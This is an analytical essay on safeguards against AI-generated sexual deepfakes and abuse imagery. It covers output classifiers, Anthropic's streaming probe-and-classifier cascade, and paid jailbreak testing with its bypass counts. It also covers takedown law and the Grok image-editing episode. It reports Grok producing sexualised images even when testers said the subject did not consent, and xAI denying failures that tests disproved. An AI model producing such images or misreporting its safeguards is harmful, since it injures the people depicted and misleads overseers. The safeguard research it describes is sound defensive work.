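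Tiny changes to an image's pixels can fool a classifier. Users of a hosted service can't make such changes before the check because they don't have the image yet. They can try to steer the model toward images that the classifier misjudges, but they also need the result to be the image they wanted.

A service that edits photos could compare each result with the upload. If the same face appears in both but the clothes are gone, the service has good reason to block the result, even without knowing who the person is. A picture made from text alone is harder to judge because a photorealistic woman in it might be invented or might closely resemble a real person, such as the user's neighbour. Face matching could identify celebrities, but to protect the neighbour, the provider would need a photo of her, and most people would not want an AI company to collect photos of them.

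Age is hard to judge near the legal line, because an invented person has only an apparent age and some real adults look 16. OpenAI handled this uncertainty in Sora 2 by applying tighter thresholds to anything made from an uploaded image in which its classifiers detected a potential minor. A 22-year-old who looks young may therefore be unable to make a beach video that the service would allow for a 40-year-old. Checking the finished picture also can't establish whether the person shown consented, and neither could checking the request.

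### Tests on video and images

For Sora 2, OpenAI tested its output checks separately from the model's own refusals. Testers wrote thousands of prompts meant to produce prohibited videos, and OpenAI ran the prompts through a version of the model that complied with them. OpenAI then measured how the checks on video frames, captions and audio transcripts handled the resulting videos.

| Type of content | Unsafe videos missed | Harmless videos blocked |
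|---|---|---|
| Sexual content, no real person's likeness | 3.96 percent | 3.80 percent |
| Sexual content, real person's likeness | 1.60 percent | 2.40 percent |
| Self-harm | 0.30 percent | 5.40 percent |
| Violence and gore | 4.90 percent | 3.00 percent |
| Prohibited political persuasion | 4.48 percent | 1.33 percent |
| Extremism and hate | 3.18 percent | 0.89 percent |

The check missed fewer unsafe videos in the self-harm category than in any other, but it also blocked more harmless ones there. OpenAI may have chosen a stricter threshold for that category, or its harmless videos may have been harder to recognise.

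Sexual videos that use a real person's likeness are the closest to the holiday photo. If the model complied every time and the errors were independent, a user facing a miss rate of 1.60 percent would need 186 attempts for a 95 percent chance of at least one success. That is useful protection on a service that suspends persistent offenders, but much less useful on one that lets them keep trying.

The false positive rates probably don't apply to everyday use. The harmless videos came from prompts intended to cause trouble, so many of them were probably borderline. If a classifier wrongly blocked even 1 percent of ordinary pictures, OpenAI's image users would lose about 30 million pictures a week.

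For Images 2.0, OpenAI measured the image check and the prompt check separately, and counted the prohibited images that only the prompt check caught. It decided which images were prohibited by combining ten judgments from an AI grader, which should reduce random mistakes but can't correct a mistake the grader makes every time. For Images 2.5, OpenAI published only the combined results of all its checks, which don't show how much the final check contributed. It had also changed its evaluations to focus on real harmful outcomes instead of matching images to a list of categories, so comparing the results with Sora's would be unreliable.

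### OpenAI's classifier for child abuse images

Companies that use classifiers to find new child sexual abuse material have had very little public information about how well the classifiers work. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, point out that platforms have relied on very few classifiers, whose makers disclose little about them.

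OpenAI (2026) published a model card for its own classifier on November 16. NCMEC, the American non-profit that receives reports of online child exploitation, helped train and evaluate the classifier using restricted data from past cases. It can also indicate whether an abuse image may be AI-generated.

OpenAI compared the new classifier with its existing tool on images that users had uploaded. It estimated that the new one would flag 48 percent fewer images while finding about as many abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). If flags fell from 100 to 52 and the number of abusive images found stayed the same, the 48 missing flags must all have been false alarms. So at least 48 percent of the old tool's flags were false alarms, and the new classifier produces at least 48 percent fewer of them. These figures don't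 give the false positive rate, which also depends on how many harmless images the classifier examined.

Other companies that tested the classifier reported different kinds of results. Reviewers at fal, which hosts image and video models, confirmed 72 percent of the classifier's high-confidence flags as new abuse material. At invideo AI, a video generator, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. SafetyKit, a moderation company, found that the classifier detected 90 percent of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children. Only SafetyKit's figure is a detection rate. The other two describe what happened after a flag, and a company might not ban someone even when the flag was correct.

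Rodriguez and colleagues report from the model card that the main signal caught about 61.3 percent of abuse images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5 to 90.3 percent for the other racial groups. Its miss rate for images tagged as Black was therefore two and a half to four times as high. If the test images are representative, abuse of Black children is more likely to go unnoticed. Lowering the threshold for everyone would catch more of these images but also add false alarms. Better training data could improve detection without more false alarms, though it may be hard to obtain because few organisations can legally hold it.

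Rodriguez and colleagues credit OpenAI for publishing the disparity and expect it to investigate the causes. Other developers of these classifiers don't publish such cards, partly because they fear criticism or even liability if they disclose how often their systems fail. As a result, nobody outside these companies can tell whether their products are better or worse.

Falsely flagging a user for seeking child abuse material can also do more damage than wrongly blocking a harmless picture. When a user tries to find such material, ChatGPT now interrupts with a warning, removes the conversation and pauses the user's access for 24 hours. Repeated violations can lead to a report to the authorities. A provider should therefore be more certain before punishing a user than before withholding a picture. It can block pictures at a fairly low score and leave bans and reports to human reviewers.

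### Text that the user reads as it appears

Most chatbots display an answer while they are still writing it, so a check on the complete answer comes too late. For example, OpenAI offers developers inline moderation, but according to its guide, the scores for an answer displayed this way arrive only after the model has finished. Developers who want to use the scores to protect the reader have to hold back the whole answer until then.

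The alternative is a classifier that judges unfinished text and can stop the generation. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, describes such a system. Its "constitution" is a written description of harmful and permissible content, which Anthropic uses to generate artificial training examples. When a new threat appears, Anthropic can change the description and generate more examples. One classifier checks the user's input, and a second checks the answer as Claude writes it. The original system required 23 percent more computation and refused 0.38 percent of real traffic.

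The second classifier examined the answer without the question, so it could miss an answer whose meaning depended on the question. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the two classifiers with an "exchange classifier" that first checks the prompt and then judges each new batch of text in light of the whole conversation. When attackers disguise their requests and answers, the model becomes less accurate. On a test of difficult science questions, two such disguises reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74.2 percent to 32.3 and 49 percent. Since the two results differ so much, someone may be able to find a disguise that reduces accuracy even less.

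### Making constant checks affordable

The exchange classifier cost 50 percent more to run than the previous system. Cunningham and colleagues reduced this cost with a cascade, in which a cheap classifier checks everything and passes suspicious exchanges to a better one. The cheap classifier can be allowed many false alarms, because its flags lead to a second check rather than a refusal.

In the final version, the first check is a linear probe, which reuses numbers that Claude has already computed while writing. For each token, the probe calculates

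score = σ(w · h + b).

Here h is the list of Claude's internal numbers at that point, w holds the probe's learned weights, b is a constant, and σ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. For a model with 27 billion parameters, the calculation takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate classifier would need about 8 billion.

Training a probe to judge unfinished text is difficult because each training example has only one label for the whole exchange. Two chemistry answers might begin with the same harmless paragraph before one turns to weapons, and ordinary training would teach the probe to score that paragraph at about 0.5. The researchers instead gave most weight to the passages where the probe was most confident of harm, so it could treat the opening as harmless in both answers. They also averaged the probe's raw outputs over 16 tokens during training,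 so that one odd word wouldn't make a whole answer look dangerous.

When the probe's score is high enough, a separate classifier examines the exchange, and the system combines the two results with weights of 0.55 and 0.45. Because the probe and classifier tend to make different mistakes, they work better together than either does alone. In a trial on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5 percent of exchanges to the classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05 percent.

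Cunningham and colleagues paid people to look for bypasses that worked across eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They counted a bypass as serious if it answered more than five of the questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Computing cost relative to the older system | Serious bypasses found | Attempts | Real traffic refused |
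|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 100 percent | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073 percent |
| Exchange classifier | 150 percent | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038 percent |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 percent | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036 percent |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 percent | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050 percent |

The clearest improvement is the lower running cost. If the older pair still added 23 percent to the cost of running the model, the final system would add less than 1 percent. The change in refusals depends on the comparison. The final system's refusal rate was far below the 0.38 percent reported in 2025, but only about a third lower than that of the researchers' own version of the older pair, and slightly higher than the rates of the two intermediate systems.

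The evidence that the final system is harder to bypass than the older pair is weaker than it looks. If the final system were exactly as vulnerable, we would expect 198,000 attempts to produce 3.7 serious bypasses, with about a 12 percent chance of finding one or none. Encouragingly, about 1,700 hours of effort produced no bypass that worked on all eight questions, but experts outside the paid programme did find such bypasses for the two-stage cascade, with considerable effort and automated tools.

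These tests concerned detailed instructions for weapons, so they provide little evidence about messages that encourage self-harm. In one comparison of classifiers on about 7,000 recorded exchanges, the researchers counted an attack as stopped if the classifier flagged it at any point in the answer. They acknowledge that this may understate how often attacks succeed. This matters a great deal for self-harm messages, because a flag in the last sentence doesn't help someone who has already read the rest.

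### Delaying the answer or stopping it midway

Suppose a chatbot writes 40 words a second, and a classifier takes half a second to judge each batch of 20. By the time the classifier flags a batch, the user's screen already shows those 20 words and the 20 that followed. If the service displays everything one second late, it can keep all 40 off the screen, and few users would notice the delay.

A one-second delay works only if the classifier recognises the harm as soon as it appears. Some answers become recognisably dangerous only after several harmless-looking paragraphs, which the user has already read by then. Stopping long instructions midway may still prevent most of the harm, since half of a complicated procedure is often useless, but a message encouraging self-harm can harm the reader within two sentences.

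Short answers are the easiest to delay. At 40 words a second, a model finishes a 50-word reply to someone in crisis in little more than a second, so a service could check the whole reply before showing it. Holding back a 2,000-word essay would take 50 seconds. A service could therefore display most answers immediately but hold back short replies on sensitive subjects until it has checked them in full. OpenAI already uses small, fast classifiers to find text about biology or self-harm, which its reasoning model then reviews. A service could use a similar first check to choose which answers to delay.

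### Video and live voice

People who request a video already expect to wait, so the provider can usually check the whole clip before showing it without much inconvenience. But each additional frame checked raises the chance of a false alarm, and a ten-second clip at 24 frames a second has 240 frames. If a classifier wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of harmless frames and its errors were independent, it would block 21 percent of harmless clips. The real number would be lower because neighbouring frames look alike. Checking one frame per second would reduce false alarms to about 1 percent of clips, but it could miss something that appears for half a second.

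A video can also be harmful when none of its frames is. A friendly picture of a politician and an ordinary sentence can become a convincing false confession when the politician appears to say it. To catch this, a classifier has to consider the pictures and sound together. OpenAI can also stop some videos before they are finished, because its reasoning model evaluates Sora 2's output step by step during generation.

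Live voice leaves much less time for checking, because a pause of several seconds makes a conversation awkward. If the system writes its reply as text before speaking, a classifier can check the later sentences while the user listens to the first. People speak at roughly 150 words a minute, so a reply that takes two seconds to write may take half a minute to say. If the model produces sound directly, there may be no text to check in advance. A transcript would also leave out how the words sound, including whether the voice imitates a real person, and OpenAI's general moderation models don't classify audio.

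Stopping a voice midway is also more abrupt than cutting off text. Someone in crisis who hears a sentence break off may feel abandoned, so the service needs a safe reply ready to continue the conversation.

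## Safeguards at distribution

If every earlier check fails, the man has a nude image of his colleague on his phone. A safeguard at distribution can affect who else gets the image, how long other people can find it and what happens to him, but it can't stop him from seeing it.

| Measure | When it acts | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Hash matching | When someone uploads a known image again | Prevents further copies |
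| Removal on request | After someone finds and reports the image | Shortens its time online |
| Search delisting | After a request to a search engine | Shortens the time in which searches lead to it |
| C2PA metadata | When a platform or viewer reads the file | Traces the picture to a tool |
| SynthID watermark | When someone runs a detector on the picture | Traces the picture to an AI system |
| Account sanctions | After a company detects misuse | Prevents repeat use of the account and may deter others |

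### Removal, delisting and hash matching

Removal usually starts with the victim, who has to find the picture and ask the platform to delete it. But she may never find it. Indicator, an online publication about digital deception, points out that much of this material circulates in private groups, in disappearing messages that victims can't access.

A search engine can delist a page, which means it stops showing the page in its results. Google's removal form has an option for content that falsely shows someone in a sexual act or an intimate state. The page stays online, and anyone with the link can still open it, but an employer who searches for the woman's name is less likely to find it. Delisting matters most when the site hosting the picture ignores her request to take it down.

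Hash matching can block a copy of a known image before anyone else sees it. StopNCII, a service for adults, computes a hash of an intimate image on the victim's device and shares only the hash with participating platforms, which compare it with new uploads. These systems use perceptual hashes, which stay similar when a picture changes slightly. A simple version shrinks the picture to an 8 by 8 grid and records whether each square is brighter than average, producing 64 ones and zeros. A platform might treat two pictures as the same if at most six of the 64 digits differ. Saving a picture at lower quality barely changes the grid, but a larger edit can change enough squares to prevent a match. *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls hash matching a partial solution for this reason.

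AI generation adds another problem, because the man can make a new nude image from the same holiday photo, and its hash may not match any on the list. The woman also needs a copy of an image to hash it, so she can't block one she has only heard about.

### What the Take It Down Act requires

U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) created federal crimes for people who publish intimate images without consent and a removal duty for platforms.

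Under this law, the man commits no crime by generating the nude image and keeping it. Knowingly publishing it online without her consent is a crime if he intends to harm her or does harm her, even only psychologically. The law makes exceptions for matters of public concern and for anything she voluntarily exposed in public or commercially. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the image shows a minor. For an image of a minor, prosecutors must prove that he intended to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child or to arouse someone.

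Threatening to post the picture is also a crime. If he tells his colleague that he will post it unless she goes out with him, he could face up to 18 months in prison, even if the picture never leaves his phone.

Since May 19, 2026, platforms have had to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown or someone acting for her. She must sign the request, identify the image, state in good faith that it is non-consensual, and provide contact details. The platform must also make reasonable efforts to remove "known identical copies". An edited copy isn't identical, so she may have to report it separately.

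The duty covers public websites and apps that mainly host user content, and those that regularly publish or make available non-consensual intimate images. It excludes email, so if the man emails the picture to three coworkers, she can't use the removal process to get it out of their inboxes.

A platform that removes a picture in good faith is not liable even if the picture turns out to be lawful, but ignoring a valid request can cost it up to $53,088. Even if a moderator thinks a request has only a 1 percent chance of being valid, refusing it carries an expected penalty of up to $531, probably far more than the post is worth to the platform. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, told Indicator that this creates a "shoot first, ask questions never" dynamic. She worries that people will use false reports against trans people, sex workers who post consensual material, and political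 speech.

### Enforcement so far

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency, enforces the removal duty. Before the deadline, its chairman sent reminders to 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok and X. The FTC (2026) then opened a website for complaints about platforms that fail to comply. In its guidance to businesses, the FTC (2026) suggests that platforms give every removal request a report number, which would help a victim prove when the 48 hours began.

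On May 20, the FTC (2026) sent warning letters to 12 nudification services. In the template letter, the FTC wrote that its staff had reason to believe the service was a covered platform and had no process for removal requests, but that this was not a formal finding. A service could fix that problem by adding a removal form. Under this law, it could then go on making nude images, because the removal duty applies only after someone reports an image that already exists.

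In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) directed victims to the complaint site if a platform had not acted after 48 hours. No FTC lawsuit or penalty under the TAKE IT DOWN Act appears to have become public by early December. *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum*, from the campaign group NCOSE, reports a first criminal conviction.

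Indicator checked 16 apps and platforms three times in the week before the deadline and found some way to report synthetic intimate images on all but one, Apple's App Store. Some of the forms were hard to find, and Bluesky seemed to offer none to people without an account. The check covered only the forms, not how quickly platforms act on reports. Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* called on companies in May to include Take It Down figures in their transparency reports. Until they do, outsiders can't tell how many requests platforms receive, how many they reject or how often they miss the deadline for acting on them.

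### How fast platforms remove images

The best test of removal times predates the law. Li and colleagues generated 50 nude images of people who don't exist and posted them on X from accounts they controlled. They reported 25 as copyright violations and 25 under X's policy against non-consensual nudity, then tracked removals for three weeks.

X removed all 25 images in the copyright group within 25 hours. It removed none of the others. It temporarily suspended all five accounts that the researchers had reported for copyright violations but took no action against the five reported for non-consensual nudity.

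The test was small and covered one platform. If the reports were independent, 25 failures in a row would be consistent with a true removal rate of up to about 11 percent, but the difference between the two groups is too large to be chance. *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online* (Li, 2026, in Hindi) attributes the difference to federal law, which backed the copyright reports but not the nudity reports. If that is right, the Take It Down Act should make X remove reported nudity much faster, but nobody seems to have published a repeat of the test since the Act's removal duty began.

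Copyright was never a good substitute for such a law. The photographer normally owns the copyright, so if a friend took the holiday photo, the woman can't file the claim herself. Even if she could, she would have to give her full name and address.

Even a platform that always meets the 48-hour deadline may act too late to prevent most viewing. Li and colleagues note that online content peaks within 30 hours. Suppose a post gets 60 percent of its views on the first day, 20 percent on the second, 10 percent on the third and the rest later. If the woman reports it after one day, immediate removal prevents 40 percent of the views, while removal 48 hours later prevents only 10 percent. If she discovers it after a month, either response prevents very few.

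But the number of views is a poor measure of how much removal matters to her. One of the late viewers might be a new employer or her child. She may also care a great deal about knowing the picture is gone, however many people have already seen it.

### Whether provenance marks survive

OpenAI adds two marks to its pictures, C2PA metadata and SynthID, and they fail in different ways. The metadata is stored in the file alongside the picture, so a screenshot doesn't include it, and many platforms discard it when they compress an upload. SynthID is part of the pixels, so it can survive both, although heavy editing may weaken it. OpenAI says it combines the two because there is no single solution, but its system card gives no survival rates for either.

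C2PA metadata is also rare. *C2PA content credentials* (July 2026), by the news media standards body IPTC, reported it in 15 of 6,845 images sampled from the web, or 0.22 percent. IPTC did not measure how many of the other images had lost their metadata. Many had probably never had any, since most cameras and editing programs don't add it.

In an October 2025 audit, Indicator published 516 posts over three weeks and found that five major platforms repeatedly failed to label AI-generated content. In its second audit, in March 2026, every platform except Instagram labelled a larger share correctly than before, though significant gaps remained.

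A missing label in these audits could mean that the generator added no mark, that the mark was lost during upload or that the platform never checked for it. The third explanation accounts for at least some of the failures, and more durable marks would not fix those. According to IPTC, Instagram recognised some pictures from Meta's own generator, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not, because they don't examine the metadata field that Meta uses.

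An edited file may carry valid C2PA metadata that omits the AI step, while its watermark still reveals it, so a platform should check both. Finding neither proves very little, because a person running an open-weight model can leave both out.

A surviving label is less useful on the nude image than on a fake flood photo. The label would show the woman's coworkers that she never posed for the picture, which could protect her reputation somewhat, but they would still see a sexual picture of her that she never agreed to.

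A label might even help a man who is prosecuted for publishing a fake nude of a woman. The Take It Down Act covers an AI-made image only if a reasonable person viewing it as a whole could not distinguish it from a real one. He could argue that a prominent "AI-generated" label makes the image distinguishable. A court might well reject this argument, since the label doesn't change how realistic her body looks. Congress could have avoided the problem by defining the offence without reference to realism.

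### What a late safeguard can still do

For a picture that already exists, safeguards at distribution are mostly useless against harm at generation, because they cannot undo the wrong of making it or reach a copy that the man keeps to himself.

A safeguard at distribution can still limit the harm caused by an image's spread. A woman is better off knowing that one man has a nude image of her than knowing that everyone at her office has it. If he threatens to post it, hash matching may also make the threat less frightening, because if she has a copy, she can have participating platforms block the image before he posts it.

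Distribution safeguards can also preserve evidence of how the picture was made. A watermark doesn't show who requested the picture, so investigators would probably need the provider's records of accounts and requests to identify the man. Such records have already led to arrests. According to Techdirt, several people have been arrested for using Grok to make child sexual abuse material, in some cases after X reported them to NCMEC.

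Fast removal can hinder an investigation if the platform deletes its only copy of the image. The Take It Down Act requires platforms to remove the image but doesn't require them to keep a copy for investigators. A victim may therefore have to document the abuse before she reports it, when she would rather not look at the image again. Li, Kennon and colleagues (2025) found in *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury* that the way platforms handle reports often adds to the harm.

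Safeguards at distribution can prevent harm at generation only by deterring someone before he makes a picture. If a user knows that the provider records his request and may report him, he may decide not to try.

The available evidence on deterrence is discouraging. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examines three websites before and after the House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act in April 2025. MrDeepfakes, a large site for deepfake pornography, closed a week later. The study estimates what would have happened without these events by using activity in the three websites' other pornographic sections to predict activity in their deepfake sections.

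Activity rose instead of falling. The deepfake section of one site had 737 more posts and 111 more new contributors a week than predicted, and a request board on 4chan, an anonymous forum, had 3,294 more posts a week than predicted. The researchers read 1,000 opening posts sampled from that board, and 86.1 percent asked for synthetic intimate images. Posters often described the targets as their girlfriends, wives, coworkers or classmates.

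This doesn't show that the law made people post more. Users of MrDeepfakes needed another site, and activity on the first site had begun to rise before the vote. AI tools were also improving, which would increase deepfakes but not the other pornography used for comparison. The data end in September 2025, almost eight months before the removal duty began, and the researchers saw no sign that these sites were removing anything.

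The study also provides little information about users who know that a company can trace them. People on an anonymous forum have less reason to expect consequences than a man who uploads his colleague's photo to a service through a paid account in his own name. Traceability could plausibly deter him, especially if the service warns him before he makes the request. It could also drive him to an open-weight model, whose developer can't monitor what he does or disable his account (Rochman, 2025, *“Unwilling Avatars” revisited*).

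### When the generator is also the publisher

A platform that receives a picture made elsewhere may not know who made it, what they asked the generator for, or whether the person shown agreed. It can check the upload before other users see it, but the person who made the picture has already seen it, so even a perfect check prevents only the harm caused by spreading it.

A generator that publishes its own output, as Grok does when it replies publicly to users on X, makes and spreads an image in one step. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* contrasts this with the older process, in which a person had to find a tool, upload a photo, generate the image in private and then post it elsewhere. At each step, the person might have given up or another company might have intervened.

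When one company generates and distributes images, its output classifier is the last chance to prevent harm from both an image's creation and its distribution. If the classifier misses a nude image, the public can see it as soon as the user can, and the victim can start the 48-hour removal process only after that. But unlike an ordinary platform, the company has the request, the original photo, the account and the finished picture, so it can look for violations without waiting for a complaint. If it finds one, it can hash the picture, search for copies and preserve the evidence.

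The 35 attorneys general who wrote to xAI about Grok asked for more than removal. According to the Washington State Office of the Attorney General, they asked the company to delete existing images and act against the users who made them, but also to stop Grok from producing such images and let X users decide whether Grok may edit their content.

A company could also show each picture only to the user who requested it and let them decide whether to post it. That would reduce the harm from spreading pictures, since some users would never post them. But a man who requested a nude image of his colleague would still get it, and the colleague would be less likely to find out.

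## Grok's image editor, 2025 to 2026

When a user on X tags Grok, xAI's chatbot, and asks for a picture, Grok posts it in a public reply. In the chat window inside X, or in Grok's separate app and website, only the user sees the picture unless they share it. In late December 2025, people began using Grok on a huge scale to undress real people in photos. xAI changed its safeguards several times over the next few weeks, so we can roughly compare what users could get before and after the changes.

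### From a chatbot to an edit button

The fullest chronology comes from the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), the findings of an investigation under Canada's privacy law for businesses. Grok's account on X began generating images in March 2025 and editing photos about a month later. In July, xAI introduced Grok Imagine, a model that was better at keeping a person's face recognisable in an edited picture. This would improve harmless edits, but it would also make fake nudes more damaging. The image generator also had a "spicy mode" for adult content, according to Desmarais's *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (2026).

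On December 23 and 24, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including pictures that other people had posted. Other sources date the launch to December 29. The button took users to Grok's website to edit the picture and download it or post it on X. If the man with the holiday photo had found it on X, he could have started editing it from his colleague's post. He could also have tagged Grok's account beneath the photo, and the result would have appeared where her friends could see it.

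The button probably wasn't the only cause of the surge in images that followed. By December 31, Grok's account had been able to edit photos for about eight months. That day, Elon Musk, whose companies make Grok and run X, shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation, that Grok produced 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million, about 14 times as many, in the nine days from December 31 to January 8.

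### The changes and where they acted

Most of the dates below rest on what the companies told the Canadian commissioner or a Dutch court.

| Date | Change | Place |
|---|---|---|
| From December 28 | Searches for prohibited posts, removals and account suspensions | Distribution |
| January 4 | Filter for requests to sexualise minors | Prompt |
| January 8 | Only paying users can make images through Grok's account on X | Access to the tool |
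| January 8 | Grok's account stops answering requests for sexualised images of identifiable people | Mainly prompt |
| January 14 | Same block for the chat window, app and website | Mainly prompt |
| January 20 | Further limits on nudity and on editing photos | Not specified |
| By June | Better detection of requests to remove clothing | Prompt |
| By June | Better detection of images of minors | Not specified |
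| By June | Tighter limits on free users of the app and website | Access to the tool |

The limit to paying users checks the account and not the request, so it fits none of the four places for a safeguard. It can reduce the number of people who misuse a tool and make them easier to trace, but a subscriber can still ask for anything. The limit also did not cover the separate app, where people could still generate pictures without paying as of January 9, according to Bloomberg Government's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026).

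On January 14, X announced the block on undressing real people, according to Kapoor (2026) in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*. X stopped users everywhere from editing images to put real people in revealing clothing, but stopped them from generating new pictures of this kind only where such pictures were illegal, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. If the limit on new pictures depends on the user's location, a man in a country that allows them may still be able to generate one of a woman in a country that bans them.

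None of these changes was clearly an in-model safeguard. The role of output classifiers is also unclear. xAI told the commissioner that it had filtered both inputs and outputs before the episode, and gave the example of classifiers that check for keywords such as "child". A keyword check would do little to protect a child in an uploaded photo if the user never mentioned the child's age.

### Counting the images

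Conger and colleagues counted Grok's posts using data from Tweet Binder, an analytics company. They ran two AI models on 525,000 of the images, posted from January 1 to 7, one to detect women and the other to classify whether the image was sexual. People then checked a selection. From these results, the reporters conservatively estimated that at least 41 percent of the 4.4 million posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women.

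The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that studies online hate, took a random sample of 20,000 images from December 29 to January 8. It classified 12,995 of them as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Of these, 101 appeared to show children. If the same shares held across all of the roughly 4.6 million images from that period, about 3 million were sexualised, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Because the estimate for children is based on only 101 images, sampling error alone means the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 19,000 to 28,000.

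Both periods end on January 8, but the CCDH's starts two days earlier. The extra days added only about 200,000 images of any kind, so they can't explain why the CCDH's estimate is 1.2 million higher. The main reason seems to be that the CCDH also counted men and children. According to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*, the CCDH's estimate for women alone was almost two million, which is close to the Times's figure.

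Neither count separated images made with consent from those made without it. The CCDH's count included images of anyone in underwear or swimwear, and some users may have asked for such pictures of themselves, as Musk apparently did. The totals are therefore better evidence of how many sexualised images Grok produced than of how many people were wronged.

The CCDH's estimate also shows how little a 48-hour removal deadline could achieve at this speed:

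3,000,000 / 11 ≈ 272,700 images a day

272,700 × 2 ≈ 545,000 images in 48 hours.

The US removal duty didn't yet apply, and it might not cover many pictures of people in swimwear. But if it had covered every sexualised image, every subject had complained the moment her picture appeared, and X had taken the full 48 hours to remove each one, about 545,000 of these images would still have been online at any time, because Grok would have replaced them as fast as X removed them. The Times's lower estimate gives a figure of 400,000.

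X took longer than that to remove some of the worst images. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29 percent of the child images in the CCDH's sample were still accessible on January 15, at least a week after Grok had posted them. By March 6, X had removed 126 posts in response to reports from users in Canada. xAI could not give the commissioner a comparable figure for its app and website because it had no reliable way to produce one.

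### What testers could still get

The commissioner cites samples taken by AI Forensics, a non-profit, of images Grok posted publicly. People in minimal attire appeared in more than half of the images from December 25 to January 1, but in close to 10 percent on January 13 and 14. Conger and colleagues found that after the January 14 announcement, Grok's account largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The new rule may have depended more on the type of clothing than on whether the edit sexualised someone.

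The private routes seem to have changed less. xAI told the commissioner that it had extended the block to its app and website on January 14, but Conger and colleagues reported on January 22 that people could still generate sexual content there. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, which carries a Reuters report from February, describes the best test of this. Nine Reuters reporters gave the chatbot fully clothed photos of themselves and one another, asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions, and said that the people shown had not consented.

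| Dates of test | Requests | Sexualised images | Success rate | Attempts needed for a 95 percent chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 14–16 | 55 | 45 | 82 percent | 2 |
| January 27–28 | 43 | 29 | 67 percent | 3 |

The last column treats the attempts as independent. The success rate fell between the two tests, but a difference this large would occur about one time in ten even if Grok hadn't changed. A user who needs three attempts is also hardly worse off than one who needs two.

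Grok usually made the image even though the reporters had told it that the person did not consent. In 31 of the 45 successful requests in the first round, they also warned that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they said they would use the picture to degrade the person. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama declined all the identical or nearly identical requests from the reporters.

The reporters didn't request full nudity or sex acts, so their results can't be used to estimate how often Grok would have produced those. Desmarais reports that a separate think tank analysis found nudity or sexual activity in the overwhelming majority of a mid-January sample of content made with Grok. Public posts were much cleaner, which would be consistent with this finding if most of the sample came from the private routes.

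Later tests also produced prohibited material, but they involved too few requests to give a rate. PPC Land's *Dutch court bans Grok from generating non-consensual nude images* (2026) describes a January 16 Guardian article in which reporters turned public photos of real women into short videos of them being stripped to bikinis, and could publish the videos on X without any apparent moderation. On March 6, lawyers for xAI and X categorically denied that Grok's image generator permitted non-consensual intimate images of real people. Three days later, Offlimits, a Dutch non-profit that works against online sexual abuse, used Grok to turn a photo of a real man into a sexualised video. That video is enough to disprove the denial, although it could have been a rare failure.

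In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found explicit AI-generated content still on the Grok platform. This is weaker evidence about generation, because a picture made in January could still be online in June.

### The company's explanation

xAI and X told the commissioner that "adversarial users" had purposely circumvented Grok's safeguards by disguising their requests in innocent-sounding words. This may well be true of the most explicit pictures. According to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, Grok typically refused to generate nudes but would show people from photographs in revealing clothes. Someone who wanted a nude might therefore have needed a disguised request, while someone who wanted a bikini picture could simply ask.

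If so, users made many of the images without bypassing anything, because no working safeguard covered those pictures until January. The Reuters tests don't show what users typed in December, but they do show that plain requests often worked after the new limits. A service can reasonably blame adversarial users who defeat a safeguard that stops most people, but that defence is much weaker when a reporter can say that the subject doesn't consent and still get the picture within two or three tries.

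xAI had also considered this kind of misuse. Its privacy assessment said that people could use a system like Grok to make realistic images for sexual exploitation or blackmail. It nevertheless rated the periodic generation of sexualised deepfakes as a "low" risk, given its existing safeguards. It had also limited how many requests people could make without logging in, so that it could trace misuse to an account and close it. The commissioner found that xAI had not considered what would happen if a large number of users made such images.

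xAI also did not assess Grok's public account separately, reasoning that the account only offered another way to use existing features. That may be right about how data moves through the system, but it leaves out the harm caused by spreading the results, since the account posts every one in public.

The company still places responsibility on users. Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026) reports that xAI, by then called SpaceXSI, argued in an October court filing that it "did not determine the content of the relevant users' prompts". In July, the company had sued a man in the United States, alleging that he misused Grok to make child sexual abuse material.

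### Why the episode can't rank the safeguards

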